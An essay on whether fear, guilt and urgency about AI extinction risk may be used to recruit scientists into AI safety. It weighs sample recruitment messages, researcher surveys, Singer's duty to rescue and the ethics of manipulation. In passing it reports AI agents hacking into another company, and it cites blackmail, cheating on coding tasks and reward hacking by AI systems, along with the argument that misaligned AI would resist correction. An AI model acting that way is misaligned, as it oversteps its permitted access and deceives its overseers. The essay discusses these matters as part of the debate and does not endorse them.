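# Whether it is legitimate to use moral urgency to recruit scientists to AI safety

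## What counts as a moral appeal to a scientist

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Engineers who test whether a new chatbot would help someone make a weapon do AI safety work, and so do lawyers who draft rules on reporting accidents. People who talk about extinction mostly have one branch in mind, which deals with loss of control, where somebody builds AI systems so capable that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. They call this an existential risk, or x-risk, a term for any risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

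The argument for taking AI risk seriously is roughly as follows. Companies want AI systems that do most computer work better than people and run for long stretches without supervision. They train these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what a system will aim for in situations that training didn't cover. A system with slightly wrong aims would have reason to avoid correction and to gather money and computing power, because these help with almost any aim. If it were also far more capable than the people trying to stop it, they would probably fail.

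People dispute every step of the argument. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects this episode with the fear of losing control of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, attributes such incidents to bad engineering and sees no existential risk in them, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

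Academics, non-profits and campaigners all try to bring scientists into AI safety. The academics include Bengio, who once thought the danger was remote but changed his mind. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, does research and "field-building", which means getting more people into the field. Palisade Research, a campaigning non-profit, has published video interviews in which twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talk about the danger.

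The laboratories also recruit, and their position is the oddest because they build the technology they warn about. *От страх до пълни глупости... ИИ може да ни заличи*, on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, relays a Business Insider account of their methods. According to this account, AI researchers tend to come from universities and want to do good, so a company like Anthropic recruits them by presenting the technology as so dangerous that they must help "save the world", rather than by promising riches. This also eases their guilt about getting rich. That is a journalist's guess at motives, and some of the people concerned describe them differently. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, summarises the Palisade interviews, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work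 directly lowers the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

### Five things a recruiter can do

A moral appeal is an attempt to move someone to act by saying that acting would be right, or that not acting would be wrong. An appeal to moral urgency adds that the reason to act is very strong and that there is little time. In practice, these appeals come mixed with other things. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. Gao combines a warning about how bad things could get, a claim about what everyone must do, and an image of the danger. To judge whether this is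 a fair way to talk to a colleague, we first have to separate these parts.

So imagine a robotics student, Ines, in the third year of a doctorate on getting robot hands to pick up objects they have never met before. Someone she knows slightly, who works in AI safety, writes to her. The plainest version of the message only states the stakes:

> I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI escapes human control in our lifetimes and kills everybody. Some people I respect say one in a thousand, and others say fifty-fifty. I can send you the argument that got to me and the best reply to it I've read.

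Ines can treat this like a claim in a seminar, which means she can read the argument, ask where the one in ten comes from, and decide that it's nonsense. The sender hasn't told her to do anything, though she can probably guess what the sender hopes for, and a fully candid sender would have told her. Without its second sentence, the message would be less honest but would still be a statement of the stakes. So what kind of act the message is doesn't depend on how well the sender performs it.

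The nearest public equivalent is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Even that goes a little past the stakes. "Should" brings in a duty, but one that falls on nobody in particular. A second message puts it on Ines:

> You know more than most people in this field about getting a machine to stop when you tell it to. If you agree that the risk is even one in a hundred, I think you ought to switch. You'd be good at it, but I also think it would be wrong to stay in grasping.

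Here she has more to disagree with. She may accept the one-in-a-hundred chance, or even one in ten, and still doubt that her skills carry over, that one more person makes a difference, or that a small chance of vast harm puts an obligation on a doctoral student when governments and companies could do much more. All of these points are open to argument, but the next message leaves less room for it.

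> I can't stop thinking about your niece. She's four. If we're right, she may never finish school, and you'll have been teaching a gripper to pick up mugs during the years when we could still have stopped it. Could you live with that?

This message has less factual content than the first, and the writer has added a picture and an accusation to stir fear and guilt. Fear may well be a fitting response to a real danger, so we can't judge whether the appeal is legitimate from the emotion alone.

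The fourth message presses for a quick decision:

> The fellowship starts on Monday and they need your answer by tomorrow night. I know you wanted to read more first, but there isn't time any more. In three years it'll all be decided.

This appeal combines a claim about the world, "three years", with a demand on Ines, "tomorrow night". The claim has serious backers. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports a similar warning from pioneers of the field, who think society isn't ready for a rapid takeoff. But somebody who fully believes that warning could still give Ines a month to think. The demand for an answer by tomorrow takes away her chance to check anything.

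In the last message the sender leans on her acquaintances:

> Everyone from the reading group has signed, and I sort of said you would too. Your supervisor's name is on it. It'll be awkward on Thursday if yours is the only one missing.

The message contains nothing about AI. But other people's views are sometimes good evidence, particularly when they know the subject, and a sender could have passed on the supervisor's view for that reason alone. Public signatures always provide some evidence and exert some social pressure. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at AI laboratories sign a pledge to make a personal sacrifice, if certain conditions are met, to slow research on making AI more capable. Its author expects the number of signatures to influence the public and governments even before those conditions are met. A long list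 would give a hesitant researcher some evidence of what informed colleagues believe, but it would also show her who hasn't signed.

Strictly speaking, only the message about duty is a moral appeal. The message about the stakes gives that appeal a premise, and those about the niece, the deadline and the reading group add force to a conclusion that the sender may never state. One reason people group the five together is that a recruiter who has written only about the niece can truthfully deny having told Ines what to do.

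### What AI researchers now believe

The effect of these messages depends on what the listener already believes. Much of the advice on outreach assumes a sceptical listener. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people in the field commonly said the movement had relied too much on theoretical argument and put people off with weird or extreme views. The interviewer warns that the sample may not represent the movement, but the assumption that listeners are sceptical is familiar, though now dated.

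The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the fourth round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, well before the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round.

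The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests that the shift happened among people in the middle and that a worried minority already existed. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. So the older audience was not quite as dismissive as recruiters remember, and about half of the newer one would agree with the number in the first message to Ines, or at least with a looser version of it. "Disempowerment" covers futures in which everybody survives, so a recruiter who quotes the 10% as the experts' chance of extinction is misquoting it.

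Other answers pull in different directions:

- 72% wanted more research on AI safety, or much more.
- Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.
- 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.
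- The year by which they gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. In the 2023 round it was 2047, and in 2016 it was 2061. Yet when AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved out to 2098.

Two ways of asking nearly the same question produced dates 56 years apart, which is a good reason to be careful about basing a deadline on them.

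The response rate was 10%, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the surveys are, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they took significant steps to reduce and measure bias in the 2023 round. Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. None of the six venues is a robotics conference, so the figures describe neighbouring fields better than Ines's own.

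A newer poll got more attention. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. This is consistent with an online poll that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October, described by the Romanian site Playtech in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In that poll, 39.2% wanted to slow this work and 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily, a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace.

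Opinion may have shifted since December 2024, when 34% preferred a slower pace, but comparing the two results doesn't establish that. Cybernews had 103 respondents, contributors to papers and preprints on AI, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true share behind "more than half" could be below half. The two questions also differed. Most of the 103 were not chiefly worried about extinction by rogue machines, since 37.9% named misuse by people as the biggest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% named misaligned AI, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

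That fits what a team at University College London found when it asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% brought up existential risk, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Karanam takes this as a corrective to the extinction headlines, and it does correct them about what occupies researchers. It doesn't contradict AI Impacts, though, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry on most days about fake news. This may be the most useful finding in all the surveys for a recruiter, because many scientists who would grant the stakes when asked don't otherwise have them in mind.

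Researchers disagree widely about the risk from AI. The Swedish news service Omni, in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, summarises a newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80%, some respondents called the evidence very weak, and others thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

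Insiders who speak publicly tend to give high estimates of the risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% with no date attached, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but says the risk from present models is low, according to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* in Common Dreams. They are a poor guide to what the profession as a whole thinks. Palisade acknowledges that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Audiences can be unrepresentative too. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken.

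Scientists have also begun to make public appeals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, urged it to declare the pace of AI an emergency (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*). On 13 October, nearly 500 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun, accused the laboratories of reckless negligence over security and called for an international body to track containment failures.

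Somebody who writes to Ines now can't tell from her job title which of these people she resembles. She may never have thought about the matter, or she may already say 10% and still work on grippers. If she's a sceptic, they will disagree about the stakes. If she accepts the stakes, they will disagree about what those stakes require of her. If she grants that too and still doesn't move, a recruiter who sincerely believes that everyone's life depends on the outcome will start to find the deadline and the reading group tempting. Which of the five messages may that recruiter send her, and under what conditions?

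## The argument that extinction-level stakes justify a direct appeal

A recruiter who tells Ines that she ought to leave grasping for AI safety can defend the message with four premises:

1. There is a more than negligible chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.
2. Ines could make that catastrophe less likely.
3. People who can help prevent a great harm at moderate cost to themselves ought to do so, or at least have a strong reason to.
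4. It is permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to tell people about duties they may have overlooked.

So the recruiter may tell Ines that she ought to help. The third premise comes from a principle that the philosopher Peter Singer defended in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), a paper about famine relief. The first three premises are about Ines, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone writing to her. Only the fourth is about the recruiter. Ines can therefore deny that she has a duty to help, or accept the duty and still object to how the recruiter is holding her to it.

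### Whether the danger is more than negligible

Estimates of the danger cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives second-hand figures of below 0.01% for LeCun, 10 to 20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and above 95% for Yudkowsky. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the middle half of the answers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey ran from 1% to 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

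None of these numbers comes from counting past cases, since there aren't any. Hinton recently told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody within a decade seemed a reasonable enough estimate, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in the International Business Times. AI Impacts itself warns that even experts may be inaccurate about something so unprecedented, as Portfolio notes. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in *Scientific American*, criticized how AI Impacts framed the extinction question in 2023.

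The premise can survive all this because it requires only that nobody has good grounds for being sure the chance is tiny. The chance doesn't have to be 10%. Three quarters of the respondents gave at least 1%. Ines may decide that they are all wrong, but she would need a reason. The spread of the estimates isn't one, because it extends upwards as well as downwards.

One possible reason is that the case for the danger rests on theory and analogy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in people doubting the danger, just as recruiters have an interest in people believing in it.

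Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly from evolution. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would not have predicted that people would love ice cream, and they think we likewise can't predict what an AI system will want from knowing what its makers trained it to do. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection could act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns moneylending will very probably condemn it too. They add that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, is human rather than alien. They also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try at making a powerful system safe, because a system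 could be hard to control for a long time without being able to take over the world, as Microsoft roughly is, and people could correct mistakes during that time. Their main complaint is that the theory makes predictions about superintelligent systems but none about the systems we can test, so good behaviour today never counts against it.

One reader's reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum was that some arguments about risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the behaviour in question may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of playing along with training to keep their own goals, a much cleverer system might too. Another reply was that the word "alien" is a distraction, since one human with selfish aims and superhuman abilities would be frightening enough. I think the second reply is the stronger objection, if only because it means we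 can take no comfort in the misbehaviour being humanlike.

The essay also predates the summer of 2026. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that is still true. But the Los Angeles Times describes the break-in by OpenAI's agents as part of what the worried side had long expected, so the theory does have consequences that we can check before anyone builds a superintelligence. The break-in weakens Barnett and colleagues' case less than it may seem to, because they had already granted that AI would go wrong in ways with clear precedents, such as "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

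The evidence is thinnest for literal extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from Scripps News, that nobody can prove or disprove the claim. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a pandemic virus to assembling Lego without the instructions, where one misplaced piece brings everything down. Even a successful plague might not kill everyone, because people live in very different places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) strictly distinguishes a catastrophe that kills billions from one that kills everybody. In the Scripps article, Soares insists that he does mean everybody and considers it the most likely outcome.

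Recruiters can make the premise easier to defend by counting disasters smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel gives its estimates over several rounds. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe by 2030, with catastrophe defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. These are good reasons to expect serious harm, but a recruiter who combines probabilities from studies like these with the stakes of extinction is cheating, perhaps without noticing.

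### Pascal's mugging and Fermi's 10%

Suppose an unarmed stranger stops you in an alley and says he will use magic powers to save a thousand lives if you give him your wallet. You don't believe him. He asks whether you're completely certain, and when you admit you aren't, he raises the offer to a million lives, then a trillion, until the small probability that he's telling the truth, multiplied by the number of lives, is worth more than your wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. The wider problem is fanaticism. A way of making decisions is fanatical if it would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough good, no matter how tiny the chance.

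A sceptic may feel that the recruiter is like the stranger in Pascal's mugging, who uses a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to get a man's wallet. The usual reply is that a 5 or 10% chance of extinction is not tiny, and that people insure their houses against much smaller risks. The comparison is fairer if the chance is below one in ten thousand, as LeCun estimates. But even one in ten thousand would be alarming if an engineer gave it as the chance that a power station would kill everyone.

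The physicist Isidor Rabi gave much the same reply in 1939, as Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences*. Early that January, Leo Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If the splitting atoms gave off neutrons, these could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep this from the Germans, and he asked Rabi to put the idea to Enrico Fermi, who was also thinking about a chain reaction at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that this wasn't remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he'd get excited if a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

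Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi's caution was about what to assert and Szilard's was about what to do, so one person could have had both, saying "probably not" and holding back the paper anyway. Bengio draws this lesson for AI in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He thinks that researchers, as scientists, should avoid claims they can't support and, as decision-makers, should take precautions before they are certain. He also warns against announcing that doom is sure to come.

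Caution about the danger and caution about the evidence can easily undermine each other. A recruiter who rightly acts as though the danger might be real may start talking as though it had been proved. Ines may read a careful "perhaps one in ten" and treat the danger as if it had been disproved.

Szilard looks good in this story because the chain reaction turned out to be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares tell it on their book's website, in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, to make a point about AI. But if 10% was a sensible estimate, about nine in ten stories that start like this end with nothing happening, and people don't retell those. Szilard himself had given up on the idea only weeks earlier, writing to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw his patent. He could also test the idea quickly and cheaply. He borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter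 Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon. Nobody can run an afternoon's experiment to find out whether a future AI system will escape control. The recruiter is also asking Ines to change her career, whereas Szilard was asking Fermi to delay a publication.

Precaution can also add to the danger. By August 1939 Szilard was drafting the letter that Einstein signed to President Roosevelt, and his fear of a German bomb eventually helped to produce an American one. Someone who joins an AI laboratory out of fear might likewise help to build what they are afraid of.

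### How much difference one scientist makes

Rabi's reply addresses the chance of catastrophe, but Ines's decision depends on the much smaller chance that her own work prevents it. The calculation multiplies the number of lives at stake by the probability that everyone dies and by the fraction of that probability that Ines would remove.

If extinction would kill eight billion people and has a probability of 5%, the expected loss, meaning the deaths multiplied by their probability, is 400 million lives. If Ines removed one millionth of that risk, lowering it from 5% to 4.999995%, she would save 400 lives in expectation, which would be a wonderful career. If she removed only one billionth, she would save 0.4 lives in expectation, and she might do more good by staying in robotics and giving part of her salary to a well-run health charity.

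| Risk that AI kills everyone | Expected lives if Ines removes a millionth of it | Expected lives if she removes a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the top of LeCun's range) | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 400 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2,000 | 2 |

Raising the estimated risk from 1% to 25%, the range of the middle half of the survey answers, multiplies the result by 25. Raising the share of that risk Ines would remove from a billionth to a millionth multiplies it by a thousand. Someone who puts the risk at the top of LeCun's range and thinks she would remove a millionth of it therefore gets a bigger number than someone who puts the risk at 5% and thinks she would remove a billionth. Yet the public argument is nearly all about the size of the risk, and the surveys that supply the recruiter's 5 or 10% don't measure how much one roboticist could reduce it.

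The AI Impacts median also covers outcomes short of extinction, so multiplying it by eight billion deaths overstates the loss. If people survived in half of the futures it covers, the 400 would become 200. The error is worth correcting, but it's small next to a factor of a thousand.

A recruiter could try to estimate the missing fraction step by step. If 10,000 people work on AI safety and together remove a tenth of the risk, each removes one part in 100,000 on average, or 4,000 lives. But somebody else would probably take Ines's post if she turned it down, and if she'd do the job only a tenth better than that person, her own contribution falls to one part in a million. If there's also just a one in ten chance that her knowledge of robot hands carries over, it falls to one in ten million, or 40 lives. I have invented all of these figures, as any recruiter would have to, and the result is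 most sensitive to the share of the risk that the whole field removes. If that were a ten-thousandth instead of a tenth, the estimates of lives saved would shrink a thousandfold. The fraction could even be negative, if safety research makes AI systems easier to sell and companies then build them faster.

The step about somebody else taking the post is the objection from replaceability. It's strong where many good people apply for a few posts, and weak where posts stay empty or an employer needs someone who knows about stopping machines. Singer discusses a related excuse. He argues that bystanders who do nothing don't reduce your duty to rescue a child drowning in a pond. But he also says that what others have done, or are likely to do, is relevant, so somebody who gives to famine relief after many others have given isn't in the same position as somebody who gives first. Ines therefore needs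 to know whether other suitable people are coming forward. The recruiter may well know how many strong applicants the fellowship turned away last year, and that number would help her more than another estimate of extinction risk.

People also use replaceability to excuse dangerous work. An engineer at an AI company may say that if she resigned, somebody else would train the same model. A recruiter who rejects this argument can't then rely on it when it's convenient, and the same goes for Ines.

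Poor fit may matter more than replaceability for most of the people who get these letters. A good roboticist who becomes a mediocre safety researcher gives up useful work and takes up her supervisor's time. Some people argued in the 1970s that famine relief only postponed starvation unless population growth slowed. Singer answered in his essay that, if they were right, they still had a duty to prevent famine but should do so by supporting population control. Likewise, if Ines would be bad at safety research, she might still have reason to give money, to campaign, or to work on robots that reliably stop when told to. The first three premises therefore support "do whatever you'd be best at doing about this" rather than "join our fellowship", and what she'd be best at may be of no use to the recruiter's organisation.

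There's still the question of whether Ines is being mugged. With a 5% risk and a contribution of one millionth, the chance that she makes the difference is one in 20 million. People accept odds like that when they vote in a large country, and we don't usually think they've been tricked. Together, 10,000 such contributions could also remove a tenth of the risk in the example above. But a voter can estimate the odds from polls and the size of the electorate. The main problem with the mugger's number is that nothing supports it, and the recruiter's millionth has almost as little support.

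The problem gets worse if the recruiter counts future generations, as the definition of existential risk encourages. Suppose ten million billion people will live if humanity survives. Then removing a billionth of a 5% risk would save 500,000 lives in expectation, and almost any estimate of Ines's usefulness would imply that she should work on AI safety. Plenty of thoughtful people believe that future lives matter enormously. But a recruiter who mentions them only after failing to persuade her with the eight billion people alive today is doing what the man in the alley did when he raised his offer.

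### What Ines owes

Singer wrote his essay in November 1971, while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. He gave his principle in two strengths:

- **Strong:** if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- **Weak:** if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant at all, we ought to do it.

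Wading into a pond to save a child ruins some clothes, which is no moral loss, so even the weak version requires the rescue. Singer believes the strong version, but he offers the weak one to show that even a modest principle would change how rich people live.

Leaving robotics would be a bigger sacrifice for Ines than ruining a pair of trousers. She has spent years on it, she's good at it, and better robot hands may one day help people who can't use their own. Most people would call giving that up morally significant, and if it is, the weak version doesn't oblige her to switch. It may well oblige her to spend a Saturday reading the argument, because she usually gives up nothing morally significant by doing so. The philosopher John Arthur challenged Singer on how much the principle depends on the phrase "morally significant", and in a later postscript Singer conceded that the weak version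 makes it too easy to escape the duty.

Under the strong version, she has to compare what she would give up with what she would prevent, so she should give up the grippers to save 400 lives, but perhaps not to save 0.4. Singer accepts how demanding this is, and says there is so much preventable suffering in the world that we ought to be working full time to relieve it. Many people think a principle with this consequence must be wrong, but Singer thinks our ordinary standards are wrong instead. Extinction-level stakes don't settle that dispute, because it already arises with famine.

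AI does differ from the Bengal famine by a standard in Singer's own essay. He thought philosophers could take a public position on famine because everyone agreed that people were suffering and that something could be done about it. He contrasted this with issues where people need an expert assessment of the facts before they take sides, and AI risk is clearly such an issue. A person can believe she has a strict duty to save the child in front of her and still think that, if there is a 5% chance the child is in danger and she can reach only a millionth of the way, she merely has a reason to help, to weigh against her other reasons.

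Most people also think we are free to choose our own work, and don't think a gifted young surgeon wrongs anybody by becoming a cellist. Arthur argues that we may give extra weight to our own interests and purposes just because they are ours, and a vocation is perhaps the most natural example. Singer rejects this because he thinks impartiality is part of what makes a judgment moral. He allows that the world usually goes better if each of us looks after our own life first, but he thinks extreme evils override that arrangement. This may appeal to a recruiter, since no evil is more extreme than extinction. But other campaigners have emergencies too. If an emergency can override Ines's freedom to choose, she has to work on whatever does the most expected good, which might be malaria.

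I think the objection from vocation is strong enough to cast doubt on the word "wrong" in the premise, but not on the part about having a strong reason. This affects what the recruiter can truthfully write. If Ines has a duty to switch, then it would be wrong for her to stay in grasping, as the second of the five messages claimed. If she has only a strong reason, that claim is false, and the recruiter should say something more like "I think this may be the most useful thing you could do".

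### Telling and pressing

The fourth premise is hard to reject in its mild form. If you notice that a colleague has left a gas tap open, you tell her, and she'd be right to complain if you didn't. AI risk may be similar, since many scientists who grant the stakes in surveys don't otherwise think about them, and may never have considered what their own estimates imply.

This supports a duty to inform, which the recruiter has met once Ines has the argument, the best objections to it and an honest account of what the recruiter hopes she'll do. A second letter with new evidence would inform her further, but a letter about her niece only makes it harder for her to say no. To defend that letter, the recruiter would also have to show that people may push others into doing their duty. We accept this when courts make parents pay child support, but there the duty is settled and the courts have authority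 to enforce it. The recruiter has no such authority and is one side in an argument that is still open.

If the duty is to inform, the recruiter must also be open about the number they know least about. A message that gives the 5% without mentioning the guesswork behind the millionth lets Ines assume that the whole argument is equally well studied. An honest recruiter would write something like "I can't tell you how much difference you'd make, and it could be close to none".

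Singer's essay shows how blunt a moral appeal can be without pressuring readers. He says it's wrong to buy new clothes for fashion's sake while people starve. But he also says at the start that he isn't morally neutral, states his assumptions, and tells readers who reject the first one that they can stop reading.

Singer also distinguishes what we should require of others from what we ought to do ourselves. Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson had worried that people would abandon a moral code altogether if it demanded too much of them. Singer calls this an empirical question, thinks the danger remote, and says it would be worth the risk to end widespread starvation. He adds that the worry bears only on what we should require of others. Recruiters are always dealing with what to require of others, so even a recruiter who is sure that Ines ought to switch has to ask separately how much to demand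 of her. The answer depends partly on how scientists react to demands.

### Whether larger stakes justify worse means

Suppose the recruiter has sent Ines an honest letter and she has said no. The recruiter still hasn't sent the letters about the niece, the deadline and the reading group. Which of these would count as manipulation depends on contested definitions, but let's say at least one of them would do her some wrong. Could 400 lives justify sending it?

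Singer's strong principle doesn't give a clear answer. He lists three costs that would excuse us from preventing something bad, which are causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, and passing up a moral good. He ends the list with a condition, that the cost must matter about as much as the harm we could prevent. If that condition applies to the whole list, a small wrong to Ines isn't comparable to 400 deaths, and the recruiter may go ahead. If it applies only to the moral good, the principle never requires anyone to do wrong, whatever the stakes.

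Somebody who cares only about consequences still has to work out what the frightening letter would add. Say the honest letter has a 5% chance of moving Ines and the frightening one has 8%. The extra three percentage points are worth 12 lives if she'd save 400, and about a hundredth of a life if she'd save 0.4. The recruiter must weigh that gain against the loss of the people the frightening letter puts off. Ines might have come round by herself next year if she hadn't received it. She might also show it to her friends in the laboratory, who then stop reading letters about AI. Each of them might have saved as many lives as she would.

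If a letter loses more good researchers than it wins, a bigger catastrophe can't turn that net loss into a gain, because it multiplies the gains and losses by the same amount. Larger stakes can outweigh only the harms that don't grow with them, such as the wrong to Ines. A recruiter who says that the stakes are too high for good manners still has to show that bad manners win more good researchers than they lose.

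A direct appeal might work, and most people think that enough lives can outweigh a small wrong, since they would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. But the person who lies to the murderer knows roughly what the lie will achieve and has no honest way of achieving it. The recruiter doesn't know to within a factor of a thousand what moving Ines would achieve, and still has plenty of honest options, such as introducing her to a roboticist who made the move and another who went back, paying for a month's trial, or asking what evidence would change her mind and then looking for it. Larger stakes are a good reason to do more of this, for longer and at greater expense. They're also a reason to write to other people who know how to make a machine stop.

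## When an appeal to fear or guilt is manipulation

A recruiter who writes to Ines about her niece may sincerely consider it plain speaking. Whether it is manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers have debated since at least the 1970s. They usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, giving someone reasons to assess, and coercion, threatening someone so severely that no sensible person would refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions into three families, which differ more than one might expect on which of the five messages to Ines count as manipulation.

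### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

One view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The pure case would be a subliminal advertisement that gets people to buy a drink without noticing they've seen it, though real ones probably don't work. By that standard nobody has manipulated Ines, because she reads each message and thinks about it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave a broader definition in 2019: "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

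The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative, whether or not it is secret, to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Manipulation then comes in degrees, and the definition depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition would capture the everyday idea, and in 2025 he proposed a legal right against manipulation that needs only an approximate one.

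Robert Noggle thinks manipulation is closer to trickery. A liar gives someone a false belief, and in a 1996 paper Noggle extended the idea to other states of mind that can go wrong. A belief goes wrong if it's false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. He defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous of a faithful wife. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant effort to clarify the subject. The account is influencer-centred because it depends on whether Iago himself regards the jealousy as unwarranted. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, think it's enough that the jealousy is unwarranted, whatever Iago believes.

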